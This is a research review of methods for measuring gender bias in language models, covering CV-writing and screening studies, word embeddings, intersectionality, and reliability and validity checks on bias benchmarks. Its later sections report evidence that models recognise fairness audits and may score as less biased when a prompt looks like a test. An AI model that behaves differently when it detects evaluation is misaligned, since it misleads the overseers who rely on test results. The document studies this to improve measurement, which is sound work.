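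Direct discrimination at one stage can cause systemic discrimination at the next. Braun and colleagues describe an experiment by Bohren and colleagues in which inexperienced Black applicants received fewer callbacks. They therefore had fewer chances to gain experience, which contributed to a gap in later hiring. A later employer could treat every CV alike and still pass on this disadvantage.

Measuring both kinds requires a record from each group and a way to change the gender on it. AI-written CVs are convenient for this, because a researcher can give a model the same instructions for a woman and a man, which makes the two equally qualified by construction. Suppose a second model then scores both CVs under both labels (the scores are invented):

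| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| CV written for a man | 80 | 78 |
| CV written for a woman | 77 | 74 |

The man's CV scores 80 and the woman's scores 74, a total gap of 6 points. Changing the label on the man's CV lowers its score to 78, so 2 points of the gap are direct discrimination. The other 4 points are systemic, because they come from the difference between the two CVs under the same label. But if the researcher changes the label on the woman's CV instead, direct and systemic discrimination are 3 points each. Neither method is more correct, so researchers should report both results or their average.

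An ordinary matched audit can detect only direct discrimination, but Keita and colleagues' test of names and wording could separate direct from systemic discrimination. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment with AI-written reference letters, the gap was almost entirely systemic because it came from the letters' wording.

### Younger women in invented CVs

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age to test whether stereotypes are accurate, because government statistics record people's ages, while it is hard to check whether, for example, women are kinder than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but the researchers found that online images and videos show women as younger than men, and that language models reproduce this.

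Researchers had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and male names. According to Nature Asia (2025), ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it rated the CVs, it scored older men higher than women. *Threat or opportunity?* (Elass and Profeta, 2024) cites another study in which AI-written CVs gave women almost a year less experience than men.

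The age gap resembles inaccurate statistical discrimination. The model has to invent details about the applicant, and it does so as if women workers were younger than men, which the census does not support. The lower ratings could then be systemic, because a model that ignored gender and preferred experience would also rate the women's CVs lower. But the CVs differed in both gender and content, so the ratings alone do not show how much of the rating gap was systemic. To find out, researchers would have to change only the name on each CV.

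The Black applicants in Bohren and colleagues' experiment had less experience because employers had turned them down, while the women in ChatGPT's CVs had less only because the model invented their work histories. A real applicant can correct an invented history by supplying her own dates, but that doesn't make up for experience she never had the chance to gain.

Stanford University (2025) reports that Guilbeault and colleagues criticise AI companies for relying too much on simple filters. A filter that checks one answer at a time would probably miss this bias, because a CV for a 34-year-old female engineer is unobjectionable by itself and the pattern is visible only across many CVs.

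### Models that write CVs and then judge them

*Automating inequality?* (2026), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by researchers at Bocconi University, examines how language models write and judge CVs. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, 60 per model and occupation. The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts. Models then rated the candidates' suitability and recommended salaries. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the two main outcomes, gender differences in the CVs and in screening, before any of the six models existed. This makes it less likely that the researchers chose outcomes to fit the results.

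Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that the CVs the models wrote for women emphasised friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties more often than those they wrote for men. Elass and Profeta had already noticed that AI-written CVs for women highlighted "non-promotable tasks", which are useful to an organisation but seldom lead to promotion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a separate program could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy after names, pronouns and other direct references to gender were removed.

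In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers were women, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where more than 80% were women, women scored higher by about the same amount. Across all occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In the occupations with the fewest women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. A small gap in average scores can produce a difference this large. For example, if men's scores averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 15, and the cut-off were 88, about 30% of men would pass. If women's average were 2.7% lower, about 25% of women would pass.

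Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when relabelled as men's for jobs such as truck driving, and men's scored higher when relabelled as women's for nursing and primary teaching. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found lower callback rates for women in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in occupations associated with women. Braun and colleagues cite audits of human employers in Australia and Sweden in which women also had an advantage in female-dominated occupations.

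In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Bocconi study, the AI researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré suggests that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed. This is plausible, since an audit's average depends on the jobs it includes. Women would score about 1.4% lower overall in an audit with three male-dominated occupations for every female-dominated one, and 1.4% higher with the opposite mix. But the mix of jobs cannot explain why the average gap in hiring scores in the Bocconi study was close to zero while the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

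The researchers found both direct and systemic discrimination. Models could score the same CV differently when the stated gender changed, and the wording that models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. In an abstract from an earlier stage of the project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) report that the bias against women was larger when models both wrote and screened the applications. A woman who uses AI to write her CV and applies to an employer who uses AI to read it could therefore be disadvantaged twice.

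*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, but these associations did not necessarily lead to biased results when it worked with cover letters.

Direct and systemic discrimination can be hard to separate when the wording of a CV reveals gender. If a program can identify gender from an anonymous CV, a screening model may also be able to. A woman's CV could then score lower because it describes less impressive work, or because the model detects that a woman wrote it. Changing the wording may not help with human recruiters. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in their cover letters were less likely to get male-dominated jobs.

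### Which explanation fits the results

Antipov reports that when the models received detailed information about education and experience, the CVs they wrote for women and men became more alike, but the bias in their ratings remained.

As Phelps's theory predicts, the less information a model has about an applicant, the more it has to fill in from its associations with her group when it writes about her. ChatGPT seemed to do this in the reference letters Wan and colleagues studied.

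The persistent bias in the ratings looks more like a taste, and if it is one, it is a taste for people whose jobs are typical for their gender. A general distaste for women would lower their scores in every occupation, but women scored higher than men in occupations where they are the majority.

Inaccurate beliefs could produce the same pattern. A model might wrongly treat the share of women in an occupation as evidence of how good women are at it. If 3% of electricians are women, that is no reason to think that a woman who applies for the job is worse at it than the men. She may even be better than average if she had to overcome more obstacles to enter the trade.

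More detail about a candidate should weaken the effect of a belief about the average man or woman, but only if the model bases its rating on that detail. An overall suitability score leaves a lot of room for subjective judgement, as did the jobs for which Braun and colleagues found that credentials did not narrow the gap. Researchers could test whether this room matters by having models award points for specific criteria, such as a certificate or five years of relevant work. If the gap disappeared, a fixed taste for one gender would be an unlikely explanation.

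The salary recommendations fit accurate statistical discrimination better, because the models' gap was larger, at up to about $186 a month, in occupations where women's real pay is furthest below men's. A lower figure for a woman may be a reasonable forecast of what employers will offer her. But advising women to ask for that figure could be self-fulfilling in Arrow's sense, because women who ask for less may be paid less, which would make the forecast look correct. When gender was indicated by names instead of stated explicitly, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite.

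Carrasco Farré reports that instructing the models to be gender-neutral changed very little. Instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. Women's scores also rose in occupations where they already had an advantage. Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on such instructions, and recommends auditing hiring systems separately for each occupation.

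## Measuring gender as a social structure

Questionnaires, association tests and audits measure gender bias in one respondent or one decision at a time. Sociologists also look for bias in the social arrangement behind those answers and decisions. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) describes gender as a social institution that works at the level of individuals, interactions and institutions. A single answer from a model cannot reveal such an arrangement, so researchers look for traces of it in large bodies of text or in patterns across many conversations.

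### Two centuries of books

Jones and colleagues looked for traces of gender as a social structure in millions of digitised English books. They trained separate word embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 2000 and compared how close words for career, science, family and the arts were to male and female words. Career and science words were closer to male words, while family and arts words were closer to female words. These associations weakened over the two centuries but did not disappear.

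The gap for career and family narrowed because female words moved closer to career words and male words moved closer to family words. The old associations persisted, with male words about as close to career words as before and female words about as close to family words. A single difference score would have hidden this pattern. Jones and colleagues compare it with what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called the second shift, in which women took paid jobs and still did most of the work at home. The comparison fits only partly, because men in Hochschild's account changed little at home.

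### Doing gender

In 1987, the sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman argued that gender is something people do in interaction, not a trait they have. People talk, dress and behave in ways that others recognise as a woman's or a man's, and others hold them to account if they don't. One example is the penalty for assertive women, which the University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked?* calls a "backlash" effect. The philosopher Judith Butler makes a similar argument in the theory of gender performativity, that repeated acts create the categories of woman and man.

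If gender arises in interactions between people, a measure has to look at exchanges as well as descriptions of one person. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models for two lines of dialogue between two women, two men, or a woman and a man, and sorted the results by topic. Two women mostly exchanged greetings, while dialogues in which a woman spoke to a man were mostly complaints and blame. A study that looked only at descriptions of individual women would miss this difference, because it depends on whom the woman is talking to. But two lines are a very short sample of conversation, and "a woman and a man" may suggest a couple.

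A chatbot also takes part in conversations, so researchers can test whether it responds to the way a user does gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested this on 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request. One added features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features. GPT-4 and three smaller open models then answered both versions.

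The wording associated with women generally drew replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies were also less formal for all three kinds of document. The differences were clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

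Copying the user's style is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Van Koevering and Field compared the complexity of each prompt with that of GPT-4's reply, and found that prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in reply complexity, and usually much less. In their example, a model given the prompt "Let's compose an email together" began with a friendly sentence to the user before the draft. If the scores cover the whole reply, openings like this could account for part of the difference, even if the emails themselves were much the same.

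Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat a user's style as a sign of gender and respond with a stereotype. But in another of their experiments, they added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, and the name had almost no effect. If the models were inferring gender from words like "maybe", the name should have affected their responses too. It seems more likely that the models respond to tentative, informal wording no matter who uses it.

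That could still put women at a disadvantage if more women than men write this way, which would be closer to systemic than to direct discrimination. The size of the disadvantage is hard to judge, partly because a plainer email is not necessarily worse. The rewritten prompts also combined several such features, whereas in the collection that supplied the requests, hedges appeared in only about 5% of full-sentence prompts and tag questions in under 1%.

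### Status beliefs

The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway studies status beliefs, which are widely shared beliefs that one group is more competent and more worthy of respect than another. Unlike a stereotype about a particular skill, such as maths, a status belief affects almost any task. Members of a mixed team expect more from the men, so they let the men talk more and take their suggestions more seriously. The men then have more influence, which seems to confirm the belief. People also assume that most others hold these beliefs, so a woman who doesn't share them may still hold back because she expects others to discount what she says.

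A researcher could measure this directly by giving a model the same suggestion from a woman and from a man, in a task unrelated to gender such as planning a route, and comparing how much weight the model gives each. A longer test could include several contributors to check whether a small initial difference in weight grows. The evidence so far is less direct than what these tests would provide.

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models to rate how warm and competent society considers seven groups. The people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated men highest on competence and women highest on warmth. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a different pattern. Asking about society's views suits Ridgeway's theory well, because status beliefs concern what people think others believe. It remains to be shown that a model that can report a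 status belief also acts on it.

The Johns Hopkins study scored GPT-4's replies for clout, or language that conveys confidence and authority, and found no difference between replies to the two kinds of wording. But Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) reports that when the researchers had an AI compare replies, it usually rated those to men-associated wording as more authoritative and competent. The AI may have rated them that way because they used longer words and more formal language. A better test would use human readers who did not know which prompt had produced which email.

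### The man as the default person

Philosophers and sociologists have long argued that people treat men as the standard human being and women as a special case. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) tested this in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, using embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. Thirty words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women. The effect size was 0.465, a little under half a standard deviation and well below the 1.24 that earlier research found for the association of men with science and women with the arts.

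Many writers used "he" by convention for a person of unknown gender, so counting how often "he" and "she" appear would have been weaker evidence. Bailey and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without words such as "he" and "man" that can refer to anyone, and got similar results.

They also predicted that if "person" tends to mean a man, words for men would appear in similar contexts to any trait a person can have, while words for women would be closer to traits that people consider feminine. In two separate lists of traits, words for men were about equally close to traits like "brave" and traits like "compassionate", while words for women were closer to traits like "compassionate". The difference for women was only just significant in each list (*p* = 0.039 and 0.049), but it is more convincing because it appeared twice and in the predicted direction.

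*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) reports a related pattern in the representations of 12 language models. Across about 103,000 English words and phrases, the models tended to associate a term more with men the more abstract it was. Among words for communication, for example, "justify" and "vindicate" were at the male, abstract end, and "crying" and "whisper" were at the female, concrete end. The pattern is widespread but weak, with an average correlation between masculinity and concreteness of −0.17 (about 3% of the variation) and only −0.09 for single words.

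Guilbeault and Desikan also collected about 12 million images from Google searches for nearly 40,000 words. Men made up 67% of the faces. Their share was larger for more abstract search terms, with a correlation of −0.22 between concreteness and male share. But the calculation counts terms with no faces as 0% male, and searches for concrete terms return fewer faces. When terms with no faces are excluded, the correlation shrinks to −0.07. The 67% figure is therefore better evidence of a male default than the correlation with abstraction.

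To find out whether models have a male default when they write, a researcher can leave a character's gender open. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear that says it must go to the river. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, for a total of 23,800 stories, and identified the pronouns for the animal. In an earlier survey, about 1,300 people had completed almost the same story, but only with the river:

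| Who wrote the stories | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four places | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| Models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The models made animals masculine less often than people did, but they made them feminine only about a fifth as often as people did. Newer models were no better. GPT-5.1 used masculine pronouns in 65% of its stories, while the older GPT-4o used them in 40%.

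Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender, and argue that this mainly removes female characters. The numbers are consistent with that, but "it" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the people avoided gender too.

Stories about workers show the opposite imbalance. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only five. The OLMo 3 family shows both imbalances. Gadhia and colleagues found that it over-represented women in most occupations, but it made animals masculine more than three times as often as feminine (11.5% and 3.2%).

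Models therefore don't have one default gender for every character. A likely reason is that post-training changed how models write about people at work but had little effect on stories about bears and rabbits. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them. Comparing both kinds of story before and after post-training would test this explanation.

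### Intersectionality

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors, in which the court considered sex and race separately. The company had hired white women and Black men, so neither comparison showed what had happened to Black women.

A measure of intersectional bias has to compare combinations of characteristics and check whether the effect of gender depends on the other characteristics, as it did in the audit where the gap between women's and men's scores was larger among Black applicants. Finding that the combined groups are unequal is not enough. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a disparity of about 2% for gender in stories about workers, but more than 10% both for ethnicity and for gender and ethnicity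 combined. The combined disparity could come from ethnicity alone. If 70% of characters belonged to one ethnic group and 30% to another, and half of each group were women, the four combined groups would make up 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of the characters, even though gender made no difference.

Stereotypes of lesbians partly contradict stereotypes of women rather than just adding to them. When Ostrow and Lopez asked people for words that describe society's view of women, common answers included "emotional", "caring" and "weak". For lesbians, they included "masculine", "strong" and "butch". A model's results for "women" may therefore be a poor guide to how it portrays lesbians.

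Ostrow and Lopez also had the three models write descriptions and stories. Those about non-binary people, bisexual people and lesbians often dwelt on hardship, such as the "whispers and sideways glances" that followed a non-binary character. A single story like this can be sympathetic and realistic, but a model that always writes about these groups this way reduces them to their suffering. The sample was small and the models are old. The researchers also turned off the safety settings after Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in early tests, so ordinary users may have seen different output.

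Most intersectional research on language models covers race and gender in the United States. The studies of women's ages in online images and AI-written CVs are an exception. Covering more categories is difficult partly because the number of groups multiplies quickly. Three genders, five ethnic groups, three age groups and two social classes give 90 combinations, and each needs enough answers for a reliable comparison.

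### How studies code gender

*Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveys 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. In 159 of them, researchers treated gender as two categories. The share fell from 94% in the first batch to 82% in the second, which dates from 2020 and 2021. In about half of the papers in each batch, researchers never explained what they meant by gender.

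Many of these studies used word lists to identify gender in text. Some widely used lists classify "uterus" as female by definition and "testosterone" as male, which equates gender with anatomy. Devinney and colleagues also found papers that dismissed "he gave birth" as meaningless or biologically wrong. Some trans men do give birth, so a test that treats the sentence as an error would penalise a model for writing something that can be true.

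Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) drew on Butler to examine gender categories themselves in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. They gave 16 openly available models sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "a man", "a woman" and five other terms, including "transgender" and "nonbinary". Every model favoured the conventional match between body and gender, and larger models did so more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and strength).

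This result is hard to call a bias without a standard of comparison. Most people described in texts as having a prostate are men, and larger models are better at predicting text. A better test would be to tell the model that a patient is a man with a uterus and check whether its output reflects this.

Other results in the study are more worrying. In the largest T5 model, all five terms were less likely to complete the sentence than a typical random noun such as "windscreen". This may be partly because rare words made of several tokens get low probabilities, though the researchers limited this problem by choosing fairly long nouns. Compared with "a man", the terms for transgender and non-binary people also raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. Hafner and colleagues warn that a medical system could attribute a non-binary patient's physical symptoms to mental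 illness, but they did not test one.

Researchers can have good reasons to use two gender categories. Official statistics may record only women and men, and software often treats singular "they" as a plural. Devinney and colleagues accept such limits when researchers state them and explain what the limits exclude. About a fifth of the papers in the first batch acknowledged that gender is not binary but used methods that assumed it was.

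### Languages with grammatical gender

Many tests designed for English don't work in languages where nouns and adjectives have a gender. Zhao and colleagues had models fill in "he" or "she" before "is the most empathetic person I have ever seen". They left French and Spanish out of this test because an adjective's ending can reveal which pronoun fits. When they had models pick words to describe a woman or a man, they had to list the masculine and feminine forms of each French and Spanish adjective. A model that chooses the feminine form for a woman is following grammar, so researchers have to count both forms as one word before looking for bias.

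Grammar also makes a male default harder to interpret. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested how three models translate the name of a profession when nothing in the sentence indicates gender. Two of them chose a masculine form about 85% of the time, and a version trained to follow instructions did so 75% of the time. In a language such as French, the masculine is also the conventional form for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, so the translation may be grammatically correct and still favour men.

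Masculine forms that are conventionally used for everyone can still make people think of men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened even when the instructions said that the forms included everyone. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) tested six models on French instructions with and without such forms and checked which forms appeared in the answers. This distinguishes a model that repeats the user's wording from one that introduces masculine forms when the user hasn't used them.

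*EuroGEST* (2025) tests models for 16 gender stereotypes in many European languages. It measures each stereotype as a shift from the model's general preference for masculine wording. If a model prefers the masculine version of a sentence 60% of the time in general, but only 45% of the time when the sentence is about being neat, that is a 15-point shift towards women, even though 45% alone looks almost balanced. In every language tested, the models favoured masculine versions less for stereotypes about women than for stereotypes about men, so the stereotypes do not depend on one kind of grammar. The link between men and abstract words also appears in Estonian and Persian, which have no grammatical gender.

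### What a gap between two names leaves out

A matched pair specifies the gender of the person the model writes about, so it cannot show which gender the model defaults to when the prompt leaves it open. A model could write equally good letters for Kelly and Joseph and still make almost none of its talking animals female. A matched pair also treats the two gender categories as given and, as in the hiring audits, holds fixed much of what a sociologist wants to explain.

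A gap between two names is at least testable, because it can turn out to be zero. A claim about a whole social structure is harder to test because it is less clear what would count against it. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* warns that stories with many women may create new stereotypes, while Finkley and colleagues object that stories without gender erase women. Both concerns may be justified, but a critic who can object to any result has not measured anything. Finkley and colleagues partly avoid this problem by naming a more equal distribution of genders among characters as their target.

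Structural ideas can also lead to testable predictions. Bailey and colleagues' prediction would have failed if words for men had been as closely tied to masculine traits as words for women were to feminine ones. Sometimes the simplest comparison is the most useful check. Van Koevering and Field set out to study something subtler than names, but their test of names made it much harder to believe that the models were guessing who was a woman.

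## Checking whether a measure captures gender bias

Van Koevering and Field's test of names is an example of checking what a result means before accepting it. Psychologists have standard checks for reliability (whether the result stays the same when irrelevant details change) and validity (whether the measure captures the construct). Van der Wal and colleagues adapted these checks to language models, and van der Wal (2026) applies several of them in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam.

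Developers often publish scores without such checks. The documentation for Google's Gemma 1.0 lists CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 and 51.33 for the model's two sizes. Van der Wal points out that the documentation does not explain what these numbers mean or what score would be acceptable.

The reliability check comes first because a score that changes at random cannot measure anything. Comparisons with realistic tasks usually come last because they take the most work.

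### Repeating, rewording and reordering

The easiest check is to run the same test again. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a few options so that other software can act on the top one. Changing a man to a woman in the prompt changed between 1% and 3.5% of the top answers. But repeating identical requests to Jev, one of the six, changed 1.4% of its top answers (135 of 9,450). So, as with the verdicts on the Reddit posts, the important question is whether the changes mostly favour one gender.

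Researchers with enough computing power can also repeat the training and compare the scores. Van der Wal reports that CrowS-Pairs scores were inconsistent across copies of Pythia, a family of open models, that differed only in the random choices made during training. Either the measure is unreliable or the copies really learned different biases. Comparing one model's scores at 99% and 100% of its training helps separate these explanations. The model barely changes in that time, so a large change in the score would suggest that the measure is unreliable.

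The next check is to reword the prompt. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that adding an explicit instruction to Winogender, a test with pronouns and occupations, changed 9–32% of five reward models' decisions. One model went from almost no gender preference to preferring the male versions (log-odds went from 0.03 to −0.35), while another's preference for the male versions shrank by more than half. Rescoring identical inputs on a different test changed at most 4.3% of decisions, so random variation probably explains only a small part of these changes.

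Testing the options in a different order is just as important. Ministral fails this test because it nearly always chose whichever of "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" came first.

If a score depends on the order, researchers can average over all orders. If it depends on the wording, they can use many wordings and report the range as well as the average. When the direction of the bias changes with the wording, an average hides this, and the conclusion should cover only the wordings tested.

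Reworded versions of a measure also have to use the same items. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models rate job applications from 1 to 5. In one reworded version, the applications with Black names were weaker to begin with, so applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points.

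A last reliability check compares a model's result on each item with its overall result. An item that doesn't match the overall result may be faulty, or it may measure a different part of gender bias, so someone should read it before deleting it. Very high consistency is not always good, because a test made of near-identical items would also have it.

### When the prompt gives the test away

People who guess what a study is about often change their behaviour to suit it. Psychologists call the cues that lead them to do this "demand characteristics". In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) looked for a similar effect in six open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

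Each prompt mentioned a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and Gao and Kreiss recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The four tasks were continuing a description, giving the first word that comes to mind, choosing the next word from a list, and choosing a whole sentence. Where the task allowed, they varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For example, one prompt asked the model to complete a description, and another asked it to do so "while inferring the described person's gender".

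They measured how far the pronouns shifted between two prompts with

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

where *P*<sub>1</sub>(*g*) and *P*<sub>2</sub>(*g*) are the shares of pronoun *g* under each prompt. This is half the DivDist score, with one prompt as the reference for the other. Suppose the shares of "he", "she" and "they" are 60%, 30% and 10% under one prompt and 20%, 30% and 50% under the other. The shift is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved.

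The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender had a larger effect (about 0.6 for most models) than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where mentioning gender had hardly any effect. When the prompts looked more like a gender-bias test, "they" became more common and "he" less common, while the change in "she" varied between models. Shifts were larger when Gao and Kreiss counted the pronouns that models chose than when they used probabilities.

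They also added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to an existing test, which asks questions such as whether women or men prefer to study a subject. A score of zero means no stereotyped association. These are the results on one of its sets of gender questions for Flan-T5, an older family of models:

| Model | Original score | Score with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 | −0.10 |
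| Flan-T5 XL | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The label made all four models look much less biased, but their answers also became less varied, so they may not have answered more fairly. A model that answered "women" to every question would also score close to zero, because its answers would show no association between gender and subject.

The main experiment is harder to interpret because mentioning gender changes the question as well as making the test more obvious. In the printed next-word prompts, the version that mentions gender also offers "they" where the other version offers "she". This may explain some of the increase in "they", and separate results for each task would show how much.

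Models may have learned from their training data to answer carefully when text resembles a bias test. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested. Human participants respond to what they believe the researcher wants, but in both cases the score may describe behaviour in tests better than behaviour elsewhere.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked more directly whether models recognise an audit. They showed each of their five models a request it had already received and asked what the request was for, either with a list of possible purposes or as an open question:

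| Applications in the request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names that signal different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, differing only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Varying in quality, with names that signal different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varying in quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

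The list fails as a measure of recognition. Models chose "fairness test" 74% of the time when the request did not compare any groups, presumably because the list suggested it. The open question is more informative, and shows that the models usually recognised a side-by-side comparison of identical applications but rarely a disguised one.

This is only indirect evidence about gender, because the comparisons were designed around race. It also does not show that recognition reduces bias. The models ranked all otherwise identical applications as equal, including those that differed only in a hobby, so recognition and equal treatment always occurred together. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites other evidence that models adjust their behaviour when they detect an audit.

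If a score falls when the test becomes more obvious, researchers can hide the comparison among unrelated tasks or vary the quality of the applications. Showing the model one application at a time is even simpler. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, no model described the request as a fairness test in its own words.

### Whether the items fit the definition

A reliable test can still lack content validity, which is the extent to which its items cover every important part of the construct and nothing else. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues listed many faults in how CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and similar tests turned stereotyping into test items. Van der Wal mentions annotation errors and items for which it is unclear which stereotype is being tested.

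One StereoSet item is the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". StereoSet counts "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as its opposite, and includes "fish" to check whether the model can process the sentence's meaning. But "determined" is not the opposite of "soft", and saying that girls are more determined than boys is also a generalisation about gender. The item therefore has no good answer for a model that avoids such generalisations. A model might also choose one word over another because it is more common.

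A test can also leave out part of the construct. Van der Wal gives the example of a definition of gender bias with two parts, stereotypes and treating men as the default. A test that measures only stereotypes would miss the bias in a model that makes almost every talking animal male.

*GenderBench* (2025) uses 60,469 prompts to test models for many kinds of harmful behaviour related to gender. The models did relatively well on decisions but consistently showed weaknesses in stereotyped reasoning and in the gender of the characters they invented, so a test that covered only decisions would have made them look better.

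To repair a test, researchers can list the parts of the definition, match each item to a part, and remove the items that fit none. They should then write new items for any part that has none. Several people should label the items independently, because frequent disagreement suggests that an item or the instructions are unclear.

### Whether measures agree where they should

Two tests of the same construct should rank models in roughly the same order. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, although both measure gender stereotypes. The correlation rose considerably after the researchers balanced the kinds of stereotype in the two tests. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the test items, which is a good reason to check their content first.

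Van der Wal found a similar disagreement when trying to reduce gender bias in GPT-2. The thesis compares several remedies that retrain different parts of the model on gender-balanced text. Two of them gave these results, where a lower score means less stereotyping:

| Version of GPT-2 | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupations and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| A few components linked to gender bias retrained | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
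| Last four attention layers retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

A researcher who used only CrowS-Pairs would choose the first remedy, while one who used only WinoBias would choose the second. The differences are small, but van der Wal suggests that the tests measure different kinds of gender bias, which may depend on different parts of the model. If so, researchers should report the scores separately under narrower names, such as "stereotyped sentences" and "stereotyped pronouns", because an average would hide the disagreement.

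Tests can also give different results because of their format. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models five gender tests in two formats. In one, the model answered yes or no about one case at a time, and in the other it had to choose between two. Measured bias was significantly higher for forced choices in 46 of the 50 comparisons. In a test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman nearly nine times out of ten when forced to choose, but treated women and men alike when asked about them separately. The two formats did not differ significantly when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

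Two forced-choice tests could agree mainly because they share a format, so agreement between tests with different formats is stronger evidence that they measure the same construct.

A score for gender bias should also not depend strongly on things other than gender bias, such as general language ability. When Van der Wal retrained a small Dutch model, its stereotype score improved from 0.80 to 0.65, but it could hardly predict Dutch any more. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen from 74 to almost 7,700. Researchers can avoid being misled by such scores if they test language ability alongside bias and don't interpret the bias scores of models that fail the ability test.

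### Whether scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks

A score can pass all these checks and still not predict how a model behaves when people use it. When word embeddings were mainly an input to other programs, researchers hoped that a bias score for the embeddings would predict bias in those programs. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the two were not reliably correlated. Van der Wal and colleagues give the word-embedding association test as an example of a measure that did not reliably predict such bias.

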